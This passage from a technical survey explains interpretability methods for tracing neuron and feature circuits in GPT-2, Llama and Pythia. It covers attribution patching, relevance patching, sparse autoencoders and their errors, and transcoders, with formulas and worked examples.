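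A positive effect means the neuron's original activation supported the original answer. This method measures a real change in the model, but it takes a separate run for every neuron at every position. A 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small would need 552,960 runs.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut and tries it on GPT-2 small. It treats the model as linear near the current run and multiplies the difference in activation by the gradient of the preference:

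$$E_i \approx \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Two forward passes give all the activations and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so three passes replace half a million runs. But a gradient only describes very small changes, and replacing an activation can move later neurons far along the GELU curve.

Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations:

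$$E_i \approx \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{a_i = a_i(x') + \frac{k}{n}(a_i(x) - a_i(x'))}$$

If only one neuron moved at a time, the average would approach the exact patching effect as $n$ grew, but each neuron would again need its own runs. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes, far too few to give each neuron a separate path, so the method has to move many neurons together. They also note that researchers have adapted integrated gradients to hidden units in several ways, and that these versions may not keep the guarantees of the original method, which was designed for a network's inputs.

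Relevance patching (RelP) still uses a single backward pass, but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among the units that contributed to it (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025). It does this by treating certain quantities as constants during the backward pass, and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

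### Freezing GELU

GELU multiplies its input $z$ by a probability, $\Phi(z)$, that rises with $z$. RelP fixes $\Phi(z)$ at its value on the current prompt, which replaces GELU with a straight line through the origin, with that value as its slope. At an input of 1, RelP's slope is 0.84 and GELU's true slope is 1.08. At −1, RelP's slope is 0.16 and the true slope is −0.08, so the two have opposite signs.

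Suppose that patching an earlier neuron moves a later neuron's pre-activation between 1 and −1. The later neuron's activation then changes by exactly 1. The methods estimate this change as follows:

| Pre-activation, original to patched | True change | Ordinary gradient | Frozen slope | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to −1 | −1.00 | −2.17 | −1.68 | −1.12 |
| −1 to 1 | 1.00 | −0.17 | 0.32 | 0.88 |

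The frozen slope is more accurate than the ordinary gradient in both cases and has the right sign in the second, but neither estimate is good. Integrated gradients is much closer but needs ten times as many backward passes.

Freezing the slope mainly lets credit pass back through many layers without growing or shrinking at each GELU. Multiplying the pre-activation by the frozen slope gives the neuron's actual activation, 0.84 at an input of 1 and −0.16 at −1, whereas multiplying it by the ordinary gradient gives 1.08 and 0.08.

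Credits can add up to a neuron's activation and still be wrong individually. Suppose two earlier units contribute 2 and −1 to a neuron's pre-activation, making it 1 if we ignore the bias. The frozen rule credits them with 1.68 and −0.84, which add up to the activation of 0.84. But removing the first unit would lower the activation by 1.00, and removing the second would raise it by 1.11. The rule overstates the first unit's effect and understates the second's because it doesn't account for how each unit changes the slope.

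The method also holds LayerNorm's denominator constant, so a neuron that works mainly by changing that denominator, like the confidence-regulating neurons in GPT-2 small's last layer, would get almost no credit. Arora and colleagues also froze the attention weights, which hides any neuron that works by changing which tokens a head attends to. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't freeze those weights in their experiments, so "RelP" doesn't always refer to the same calculation.

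These approximations affect which neurons the method selects, but they don't directly inflate the circuits' scores, because Arora and colleagues tested the circuits in the original model, with nothing frozen.

### How well RelP works on GPT-2

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the Mary-and-John task. In each pair, they swapped the two names' roles. They then measured the correlation between the estimated and true effects:

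| Model | Feed-forward outputs, gradient | Feed-forward outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, gradient | Attention outputs, RelP | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |

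The improvement for feed-forward layers is dramatic. In GPT-2 large, the ordinary gradient was useless and RelP was nearly perfect.

However, these scores are for whole layers, not individual neurons. The researchers summed the scores across each layer's output coordinates, so errors within a layer could cancel out. In GPT-2 small, the biggest visible improvement was in the first feed-forward layer, the only one that Wang and colleagues found to matter much by itself on this task. A few large values can strongly affect a correlation, so getting that one layer right could explain much of the jump from 0.195 to 0.992. The result is encouraging for neuron tracing in GPT-2, but it doesn't show that RelP correctly ranks the 3,072 neurons within a layer.

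RelP's advantage also varies between models and tests. Arora and colleagues tested RelP on a benchmark of circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers in Llama 3.1. Its average error over five tasks was 0.08, the same as that of a method based on ordinary gradients. The best version of integrated gradients had an average error of 0.10.

### Subject-verb agreement in about 200 neurons

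The main neuron-level experiment used four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". For each kind, Arora and colleagues scored every neuron on 300 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a noun was singular or plural. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and mean-ablated the rest. They then tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs, measuring the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

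Switching from coordinates of the layer's output to neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits. Using RelP closed that gap, and about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has 458,752 neurons, and each counts as a separate unit at each token position, so 200 is a tiny share of the candidates.

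The SAEs in this comparison came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight features for every coordinate of the vectors they reconstruct. The SAE circuits could also include the reconstruction error, which makes high faithfulness easier to reach. In tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neuron circuits were also far smaller than circuits of output coordinates and close in size to circuits of SAE features.

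The comparison counts the units a circuit needs, but a circuit of 200 neurons could be as small as a circuit of features and still be harder to understand. It also covers only feed-forward neurons. The attention layers kept running, so the 200 neurons account for the feed-forward layers' contribution but don't explain how attention heads carry the noun's grammatical number to the verb.

The circuits had a sensible layout. In prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", neurons in the middle layers responded to whether the subject noun was singular or plural, and neurons in very late layers responded to the form of the upcoming verb. One neuron in layer 17 fired on plural nouns in several languages.

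### Adding the connections

A list of neurons says nothing about which ones drive which. Arora and colleagues therefore applied RelP a second time, to measure how much a source neuron $s$ contributes to a target neuron $t$. They then scaled the result by the target's own score $S_t$:

$$F_{s\to t} = \frac{1}{a_t}\left(a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\right) S_t$$

The derivative comes from the frozen model. For a direct connection at one token position in GPT-2, the frozen slope would cancel, and the connection's score would be the source's share of the target's pre-activation multiplied by the target's score. If a source contributed 0.5 to a pre-activation of 2, and the target accounted for 0.4 of the logit difference, the connection would account for 0.1 of it. The source's share comes from the same sum that Knittel and Pfister use, but computed on one prompt instead of averaged over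 a large sample of text.

To test the connections, the researchers started with the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections on each example. They removed the weakest connections, along with any neuron that had lost all its inputs or all its outputs. About 100,000 connections were enough for faithfulness above 80%. The best way to measure connection strength counted only direct effects, blocking paths through other feed-forward layers. It did better than integrated gradients and a version that counted indirect paths. The circuits contain few neurons, but 100,000 connections are still too many for a person to read.

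### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which takes two steps of reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic had already studied this task with cross-layer transcoders, a kind of learned dictionary. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat-tuned version of the model.

There was no second prompt this time. RelP instead compared each activation with zero, and the researchers traced back from the sum of the five highest logits. They kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of that total, which left 257. From these, they picked 23 by hand whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

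| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

To check these roles, they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group didn't change the top answer.

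They also varied the strongest "say a capital" neuron alone across a set of 50 such questions. In more than half of them, this could switch the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital.

The evidence for the full six-part explanation is weaker. The researchers chose a separate factor for each group, and the groups reflect their judgement about 23 of the 257 neurons. Some labels also fit loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons has a description that is mainly about Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas.

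### What gated layers may change

None of these results are from GPT-2, and Llama's gated neurons differ from GPT-2's in ways that may matter here. A gated activation is a product of two values, so multiplying each value by its gradient and adding the results counts the product twice. For 2 × 3 = 6, each factor gets a credit of 6, for a total of 12. Arora and colleagues correct for this by halving the gradient, which is unnecessary for GPT-2.

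A bigger difference is that gated neurons, unlike GPT-2's, can have strongly negative activations. In the Dallas circuit, 13 of the 23 neurons mattered for their negative activations. The automatic descriptions treat the two signs separately, and a neuron's two descriptions can be unrelated, so one gated neuron can in effect act as two units. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a model represent more features without losing sparsity, in which case GPT-2's circuits could be larger.

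The best evidence on this comes from Pythia, a family of open models that, like GPT-2, use GELU without gates. Pythia differs from GPT-2 in other ways, such as running the attention and feed-forward layers in each block in parallel. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) applied RelP to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b and found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Mean-ablating this circuit removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number moved the preference 83% of the way to its value on that sentence.

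The researchers built part of the circuit by hand, adding some neurons they had found by another method and then removing three that seemed redundant. The attention head alone scores 67% and 68%, so we can't tell from the totals how much the neurons contribute.

The number of top-ranked neurons at the subject noun needed to reach 50% on both measures is more informative about the neurons. Pythia-1b needed about 31. The researchers also studied ten copies of the smaller Pythia-410m, trained from different random starting points. Two had problems during training, and the other eight needed between 6 and 58. Sparse neuron circuits therefore don't depend on gating. But early in training, when the eight copies were already good at the task, they needed between 345 and 766. Since the number varies so much with training, we can't predict GPT-2's number from the Pythia results.

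### What exists for GPT-2

Neuron circuits for GPT-2 exist, but the published examples use other methods. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment by Clement and Joseph, who used a test prompt ending with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". They patched every neuron in a layer of GPT-2 large and found one responsible for predicting "an". This is the most direct form of prediction tracing, but it identified one neuron rather than a circuit. *Darkness Visible* (2026) interprets 27 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small as a system that controls when the layer intervenes, and leaves about 3,040 others unexplained.

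Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) came closer to a full circuit in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*. They trained a mask for every unit in GPT-2, including its neurons. A mask of 1 keeps a unit's normal activation, and a mask of 0 replaces it with the activation from an altered prompt. They trained the masks to preserve the model's behaviour while keeping few units.

On the Mary-and-John task, this removed 73.6% of the neurons, and the circuit still predicted the right name 96% of the time. On a task about matching pronouns to names, it removed 91.1%, and the circuit was 98% accurate. It removed a similar proportion on a task about comparing years. In GPT-2 small, that leaves about 9,700 neurons for the first task and 3,300 for the second.

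These circuits are far larger than Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, but the two counts come from different tests. Haider and colleagues pruned attention along with the neurons, and the number of neurons left depends on how strongly training penalises keeping them. The difference therefore doesn't establish that GPT-2 needs thousands of neurons where Llama needs hundreds.

The software for a fairer comparison is already available. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that includes RelP and validates it on GPT-2's Mary-and-John task. The library's default "neuron" is a coordinate of the layer's output, so users must change a setting to get the true neurons. An obvious next step would be to repeat the subject-verb agreement experiment in GPT-2 small with both RelP and integrated gradients, then check the highest-ranked neurons by actually patching them.

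### One prompt or all text

Knittel and Pfister's lists cover all kinds of text and aren't tied to a particular behaviour, whereas prediction tracing covers one behaviour on a few prompts. A neuron can be very important by one method's measure and hardly important by the other's.

Suppose an earlier neuron fires on one token in 10,000 and then adds 3 to a later neuron's pre-activation. The variance of its contribution is only about 0.0009, so the variance-based score would be very low, even though the neuron could determine the prediction on a prompt where it fires. Conversely, a neuron that always adds the same amount has no variance in its contribution, but the version of RelP that compares activations with zero can attribute a lot of the prediction to it. Arora and colleagues ran into this problem and removed by hand 12 neurons that were active everywhere. Using a second prompt as the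 comparison largely avoids the problem, since an activation that doesn't change between the prompts gets an attribution of zero.

Circuits traced from a few prompts may not hold for other prompts, even on the same task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models, and kept the top 10% of neurons for each example as its circuit. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of each example's circuit. But those shared neurons often mattered, and ablating them generally hurt their own task much more than other tasks.

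The top 10% contains tens of thousands of neurons, many of which are probably unimportant, so some of the disagreement between examples must be noise. Circuits also differ between methods. In the same study, circuits from RelP and from a version of integrated gradients had an overlap of only 0.16, where 1 means identical. In Pythia-1b, however, Yao and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons. The results may differ because the strongest neurons are fairly robust to the choice of method, while weaker ones depend on it. In Yao and colleagues' tests, two versions of RelP shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

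### Reading the result

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the Dallas example, they had to discard more than 90% of the 257 neurons to make a readable diagram. They call for better ways to group neurons and to describe them automatically.

Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automates both steps. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also uses a language model to group units, and makes a first comparison between neurons and transcoder features on the state-capitals questions. It groups units without using their layers, their tokens, or the influences between units that tracing found.

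A more serious problem with automatic descriptions is that they can obscure a neuron's role in a particular task. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems in Llama and found a neuron in layer 28 that contributed almost exclusively when the answer ended in 7. Its automatic description, based on the text that activates it most, was about years in discussions of US presidents and history. The description included 2017 as an example, which was a clue, but a reader looking for neurons that do arithmetic would probably have passed over the neuron.

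## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of crossing a feed-forward layer

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they only describe what is present at one point in the model. Explaining a feed-forward layer also means showing how the features before it produce the features after it. In GPT-2 small, the link between two features runs through up to 3,072 neurons, so it changes with the text.

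### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE takes a vector $x$ of activations, such as the residual stream at one token, and rebuilds it in two steps. The encoder computes an activation for each feature, and the decoder adds up the features' output directions in those proportions:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat x = W_D f + b_D$$

Each row of $W_E$ is one feature's encoder direction, and each column of $W_D$ is one feature's decoder direction. Training leaves GPT-2 alone and adjusts only the SAE, to minimise

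$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but a count has no useful gradient. A larger $\lambda$ makes the activations sparser and the reconstruction less accurate. The decoder directions need a maximum length, usually 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction.

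The penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of properties even when it has found the right directions. If $x$ contains one property with strength $g$, the loss is $(g-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = g - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the SAE records a property of strength 1 as 0.8 and misses any property of strength 0.2 or less. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) corrected for this in GPT-2 small by retraining the decoder and the scale of each feature without the penalty. Training each SAE on a billion tokens took 20 hours on one A100 GPU.

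The SAE's loss does not depend on how GPT-2 computed $x$ or on what later layers do with it, so an SAE could reconstruct a layer's output perfectly yet give no information about how the layer produced it.

### The SAEs available for GPT-2 small

There are three natural places to put an SAE near a feed-forward layer. On the residual stream, it describes everything the model has accumulated so far at that token. On the hidden activations, it regroups the layer's 3,072 neurons. On the layer's output, it describes what the layer adds to the stream. Free SAEs exist for all three:

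| Activations | Numbers per token | Features per SAE | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before each block | 768 | 24,576 | February 2024 |
| Feed-forward hidden activations | 3,072 | 32,768 | December 2023 |
| Feed-forward output | 768 | 32,768 | December 2023 |
| Feed-forward output | 768 | 32k or 128k | June 2024 |

The December 2023 SAEs come from OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small*, which covers all 12 layers. OpenAI trained them on about 64 million tokens. It also trained the June 2024 set, and Hugging Face hosts copies as jbloom's *GPT2-Small-OAI-v5-32k-mlp-out-SAEs* and *GPT2-Small-OAI-v5-128k-mlp-out-SAEs*. Readers can browse many of the SAEs' features on Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page, which also lists SAEs for attention layers. Neuronpedia added the model's own neurons in November 2026.

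The residual-stream SAEs come from Bloom (2024), *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. On average, 5 to 70 features are active per token, depending on the layer. Replacing the real stream with a reconstruction raises GPT-2 small's loss from about 3.3 to as much as 3.6. This corresponds to a rise in perplexity from 27 to 37, which is a lot of damage for what Bloom describes as a high-quality reconstruction.

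### Why the links change with the input

Suppose an earlier feature $k$, with activation $f_k$ and decoder direction $d_k$, is present in the stream that a feed-forward layer reads. A later feature $j$ reads the layer's output with encoder direction $e_j$. The layer's output is a sum over neurons, so the number that enters feature $j$'s ReLU is

$$h_j = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} (e_j \cdot v_i)\,\mathrm{GELU}(z_i) + \text{constant}$$

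where $v_i$ is neuron $i$'s output vector and $z_i$ its pre-activation. The earlier feature contributes $f_k(\tilde w_i \cdot d_k)/Z$ to each $z_i$, where $\tilde w_i$ is the neuron's input weights and $Z$ is LayerNorm's denominator. If we hold $Z$ fixed, a small change in feature $k$ affects feature $j$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial f_k} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{3072} (e_j\cdot v_i)\;\mathrm{GELU}'(z_i)\;(\tilde w_i\cdot d_k)$$

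The two dot products are fixed once the SAEs are trained, but the slope between them depends on each neuron's current input, which depends on everything else in the residual stream.

Even with only two neurons, the link between two features can change sign from one text to another. Suppose feature $k$ raises both neurons equally, and feature $j$ has input weights of 1 on the first and −1 on the second. On a text where their pre-activations are 2 and −2, the slopes are 1.09 and −0.09, so the link (leaving out $Z$) is 1.17. Swapping the two pre-activations changes the link to −1.17. If both are 2, the link is zero.

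Direct links between GPT-2's own neurons are fixed apart from $Z$. Using the SAE's more readable units means giving up those fixed links. Putting the SAE on the hidden activations doesn't help, because those activations also come after the GELU.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that features tend to combine very many neurons, so a researcher usually can't follow the neurons one at a time, as they could if each feature used only two or three. The paper illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence might show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature would have any effect in a different sentence.

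### Linearising the layer for one input

The usual repair, as in attribution patching, is to treat the layer as linear near one particular input $x_0$. The gradient

$$n_j = \nabla_x\big(e_j \cdot \mathrm{FFN}(x)\big)\Big|_{x=x_0}$$

is a direction in the stream before the layer that stands in for feature $j$ after it. The estimated contribution of feature $k$ is then $f_k\,(n_j \cdot d_k)$, and dot products with the token embeddings show which words should activate feature $j$. This replaces thousands of nonlinear neurons with a single vector.

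Researchers tried this on toy transformers with one and two layers. In the two-layer model, they studied a feature that fires on the quotation mark opening a value in a Python dictionary. They compared the predicted and actual effects of adding each first-layer feature. The predictions were good on a prompt where the feature was strongly active, but useless on one where it was inactive. The gradient vectors were fairly consistent across the 24 most strongly activating examples, with an average cosine of 0.70, but the average between those and the 24 weakest examples was only 0.11.

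The linear version can therefore explain why a feature fired, but it explains poorly why the feature didn't fire on other inputs or what would have made it fire. It can also be wrong when the feature does fire. For example, it indicated that attention hardly mattered for a feature that responds to "'t" in words like "doesn't", but replacing the attention output made a clear difference.

The researchers had also hoped that a few first-layer features would account for the quotation-mark feature, but no small group stood out. Of the 16,384 first-layer features, 512 had scores more than two standard deviations from the mean, which is about the proportion one would expect from a bell curve.

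Averaging the gradient over many inputs gives a more general description, but Dunefsky and colleagues note that it loses how much a connection mattered on a particular input. They propose transcoders as a way to get both kinds of information.

### Feature circuits and their error terms

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues used gradients to build whole circuits out of SAE features. They trained SAEs for the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, and kept each SAE's reconstruction error as a separate term:

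$$x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

With the error $\varepsilon(x)$ included, the model's behaviour doesn't change at all. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

They used integrated gradients to estimate the effect of each feature and each error on the output, and discarded those that scored below a threshold. To score a link from $u$ to $d$, they multiplied the change in $u$ between two prompts by the gradient of $d$ with respect to $u$, and then by the gradient of the output with respect to $d$. For links between successive points in the residual stream, they subtracted the part of the effect that passes through the attention and feed-forward features in between, because those features have their own links and the effect would otherwise be counted twice.

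Fewer than 100 features and errors explained most of the model's preference for the right verb in sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". The researchers interpreted a circuit of 86 such units for these sentences. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of the clause "that the managers like", and others promoted the matching verb form. This algorithm is clear and plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the behaviour lay outside it.

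The error terms also limit what these circuits explain. Each error is a whole vector that nobody has interpreted, and it may be important to how the circuit works. Removing the residual-stream errors made the model's performance collapse. Removing the attention and feed-forward errors did less damage, perhaps because the residual stream carries the output of every earlier layer. The scores also start at the model's third layer, since features in earlier layers mostly respond to specific words and might not carry over to new sentences.

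SAE errors look systematic rather than random. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a linear function of the original activation can predict a large fraction of the error vector. The size of a small SAE's error on a token also predicts the size of a large SAE's error on that token, so some tokens seem to be hard for SAEs of any width.

Feature circuits can be useful without being complete. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier mostly learned gender, and it identified the profession with 61.9% accuracy on a balanced test set. The researchers examined the 67 features in its circuit and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant, many of them related to gender. Accuracy rose to 88.5%. To do this, they needed to know what the features meant and that they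 affected the classifier's output, but not how one feature produced another.

### Testing the links in GPT-2 small

A small team later applied the same approach to GPT-2 small to test whether the links could explain ordinary predictions. They scored each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's loss, and kept the highest-scoring features in every attention layer, feed-forward layer and point in the stream. They then computed the links between neighbouring layers, corrected for double counting, and worked backwards from the prediction.

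They reasoned that if a circuit explains a prediction, its last and strongest feature should at least point to the right token. They tried five prompts:

| Prompt | GPT-2's top prediction | What the strongest final feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Various surnames that go with "Michael" |
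| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | The right word |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Not the right word |

The team counted only the first and fourth as successes, and the links didn't help explain even those. For both prompts, the three strongest links came from two features whose meaning was unclear and one for casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and at least one of the unclear ones were the same for both prompts, even though a closing parenthesis and the word "question" have little in common. The team concluded that these circuits failed as full explanations. Individual features were often relevant, and removing an interpretable one usually had a sensible effect, but the links didn't explain the model's output.

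They attributed the problem to the SAEs being local. Each SAE approximates the model's state at one point, and they thought these approximations couldn't be combined into a full explanation. They suggested that features spanning several layers were probably necessary, citing Anthropic's success in explaining two-digit addition with cross-layer transcoders.

Five prompts are enough to show that the method can fail, but too few to show how often. The diagnosis is also untested, since the team didn't try cross-layer features on the same prompts. The changing slopes inside each feed-forward layer or the SAEs' errors could also be the cause.

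The choice of loss function may also have contributed to the result for "Make America Great". GPT-2 gave lowercase "again" a probability of 3%, which accounted for most of the remaining loss. Raising the logits of both spellings equally would reduce the loss at a rate of 0.02, while raising only the capitalised one would reduce it at a rate of 0.05. A feature for capitalised words could therefore score higher than a feature for the word "again".

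### Circuits with fixed links

Ge and colleagues obtained more readable circuits in GPT-2 small by avoiding the need to trace features through the feed-forward layers' nonlinearity. They used ordinary SAEs for the word embeddings and attention outputs, but replaced each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, which predicts the layer's output directly from its input. A link into a transcoder feature is then a fixed product of weights, just like a link into a neuron. Attention is still nonlinear, so they held the attention patterns constant and analysed separately what caused them.

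One example is a feature in the second attention layer that fires on text inside square brackets. In the template "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for opening brackets, from the first feed-forward layer, supplied about 104% of the activation at the "1"s, 103% at the "2" and 314% at the "3". These figures can exceed 100% because other features, mainly one for closing brackets, subtract from the total. In effect, GPT-2 adds up the opening brackets and subtracts the closing ones. One attention head carried most of the signal.

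On the Mary-and-John task, the circuits used the same kinds of attention head that Wang and colleagues had found, but their features differed with the order of the names. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", a feature marks "Mary" as the name after "and", and later features retrieve the name in that position. With the first two names swapped, "Mary" comes before "and", and the model relies instead on a feature for the main person or object in the text. The answer and the heads are the same for both orders, so studying heads alone had not shown this difference. If this holds generally, it could help explain why circuits for this task can get different faithfulness scores for the two name orders.

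These results count somewhat against the idea that circuits need features spanning several layers, since each of these transcoders covers only one layer. But the researchers chose examples with a clear structure and studied them closely, which is an easier test than explaining an arbitrary prediction. They acknowledge that their circuits may not generalise to other inputs. They also removed all the error terms before looking for a circuit. Those errors were considerable, since in most layers the transcoders captured only 73–82% of the variance in the feed-forward output.

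### How harmful are the errors?

An SAE's error might be harmless if it consisted of details that don't affect GPT-2's predictions. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) tested this with Bloom's residual-stream SAEs on 2 million tokens. Gurnee replaced the stream with its reconstruction and measured the change in GPT-2 small's predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For comparison, he moved the original stream in a random direction by the same distance as the SAE's error.

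The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. Shrinkage doesn't explain the residual-stream result, because scaling the original stream to the length of the reconstruction had almost no effect. A build-up of errors over many tokens doesn't fully explain it either. When Gurnee altered a single token, the residual-stream reconstruction still damaged the prediction at that token more than twice as much as a random error did. The effect also varied a lot around the average. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as random errors, and others were far worse.

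One possible explanation is that random directions are too easy a comparison. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction that later layers read. A random error of length 10 typically changes the activation's component along that direction by about 0.36, compared with 10 for an error pointing along it. One commenter on the post argued that the result might favour SAEs, because errors made of real features should do more damage than noise. Gurnee replied that nearly every reconstruction should then be unusually harmful, but many weren't.

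In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the test with more realistic random errors. For each error's direction, they used the difference between two random vectors drawn with the same mean and covariance as GPT-2's real activations. This removed most of the gap. Before the seventh block, where they did most of their experiments, SAE errors and these random errors had nearly the same effect, but the comparison varied considerably between layers.

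The errors are therefore less strange than they first appeared, but this isn't very reassuring, because on average they do at least as much damage as a realistic random change of the same size. A good summary should lose mainly information the model doesn't use, so its errors should do less damage than that.

Real activations in GPT-2 sit on plateaus, where small changes barely affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features and found that they lacked these plateaus, even when they matched some of the statistical and geometric properties of real feature combinations. A list of active features therefore seems to leave out something about how they combine.

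End-to-end SAEs can make the errors less harmful because they learn to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. Lee and Heimersheim note that reconstructions from end-to-end SAEs tend to be far from the original activations yet change the predictions little. But pushing the stream along an end-to-end SAE feature didn't affect the output more than pushing it along an ordinary SAE feature. Even when the predictions are preserved, later layers might compute them differently from the reconstruction than from the original activations.

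### Splitting and absorption

Even an SAE with no reconstruction error could have misleading features, because the features depend on how many the researcher chooses to include. In feature splitting, one feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower features in a larger one. For example, Ge and colleagues' SAE has separate features for text in square brackets and text in round brackets. A smaller SAE might have one feature for both, while a larger one might separate brackets in code from brackets in citations.

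Splitting matters for tracing because it changes the number of links. If one feature becomes five in a wider SAE, a single link may become five, and no width is obviously the right one. Researchers who compared SAEs of different widths found that, besides splitting features, the larger ones had features for information the smaller ones had missed entirely, and some that combined several of the smaller SAE's features.

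Absorption occurs when a general feature stops firing in certain cases because a more specific feature already represents it there. Suppose GPT-2 represents New York and Central Park as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and that text about Central Park always contains both. An SAE with one feature for each direction activates both at strength 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. Alternatively, the Central Park feature alone could write both directions, with an activation of $\sqrt 2$. The reconstruction is just as good, but the penalty is only $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a "New York" feature that fires on text about Brooklyn or Broadway but not on text about Central Park.

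Someone looking at the strongest examples of that feature would see only New York and have no reason to suspect a gap. A circuit traced from a prompt about Central Park would then suggest that GPT-2 never used the general idea of New York, even though that information was in the stream and later neurons could read it. Transcoders make the links across a feed-forward layer fixed, but they usually have the same sparsity penalty, so their features can also split and absorb each other.

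## Transcoders: replacing the layer with a sparse one

A transcoder imitates a whole feed-forward layer instead of describing one point in the model, so the links between features stay fixed across inputs. But those links belong to an approximate copy of GPT-2, which can produce the right output by a different method than the original.

### From SAE to transcoder

The transcoders that Dunefsky and colleagues trained are feed-forward layers too, but they are much wider than the originals, use ReLU instead of GELU, and have few active units on any token. A transcoder reads the same input as the layer it imitates:

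$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat y = W_D f + b_D$$

These equations have the same form as an SAE's. The difference is in the loss, which compares $\hat y$ with the layer's real output instead of with the transcoder's own input:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{FFN}(x) - \hat y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

A feature's encoder and decoder directions can therefore be quite different, as a neuron's input weights and output vector can. For example, a feature could detect a surname and output a prediction about the next word.

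For GPT-2 small, each transcoder had 24,576 features, or eight for every neuron in the layer. Training one on 60 million tokens of web text took about half an hour on an A100 GPU.

### A fixed weight between two features

Suppose feature $k$ in one layer has activation $f_k$ and decoder direction $d_k$, and feature $j$ in a later layer has encoder direction $e_j$. The residual stream is a sum, so at a given token feature $k$ directly contributes

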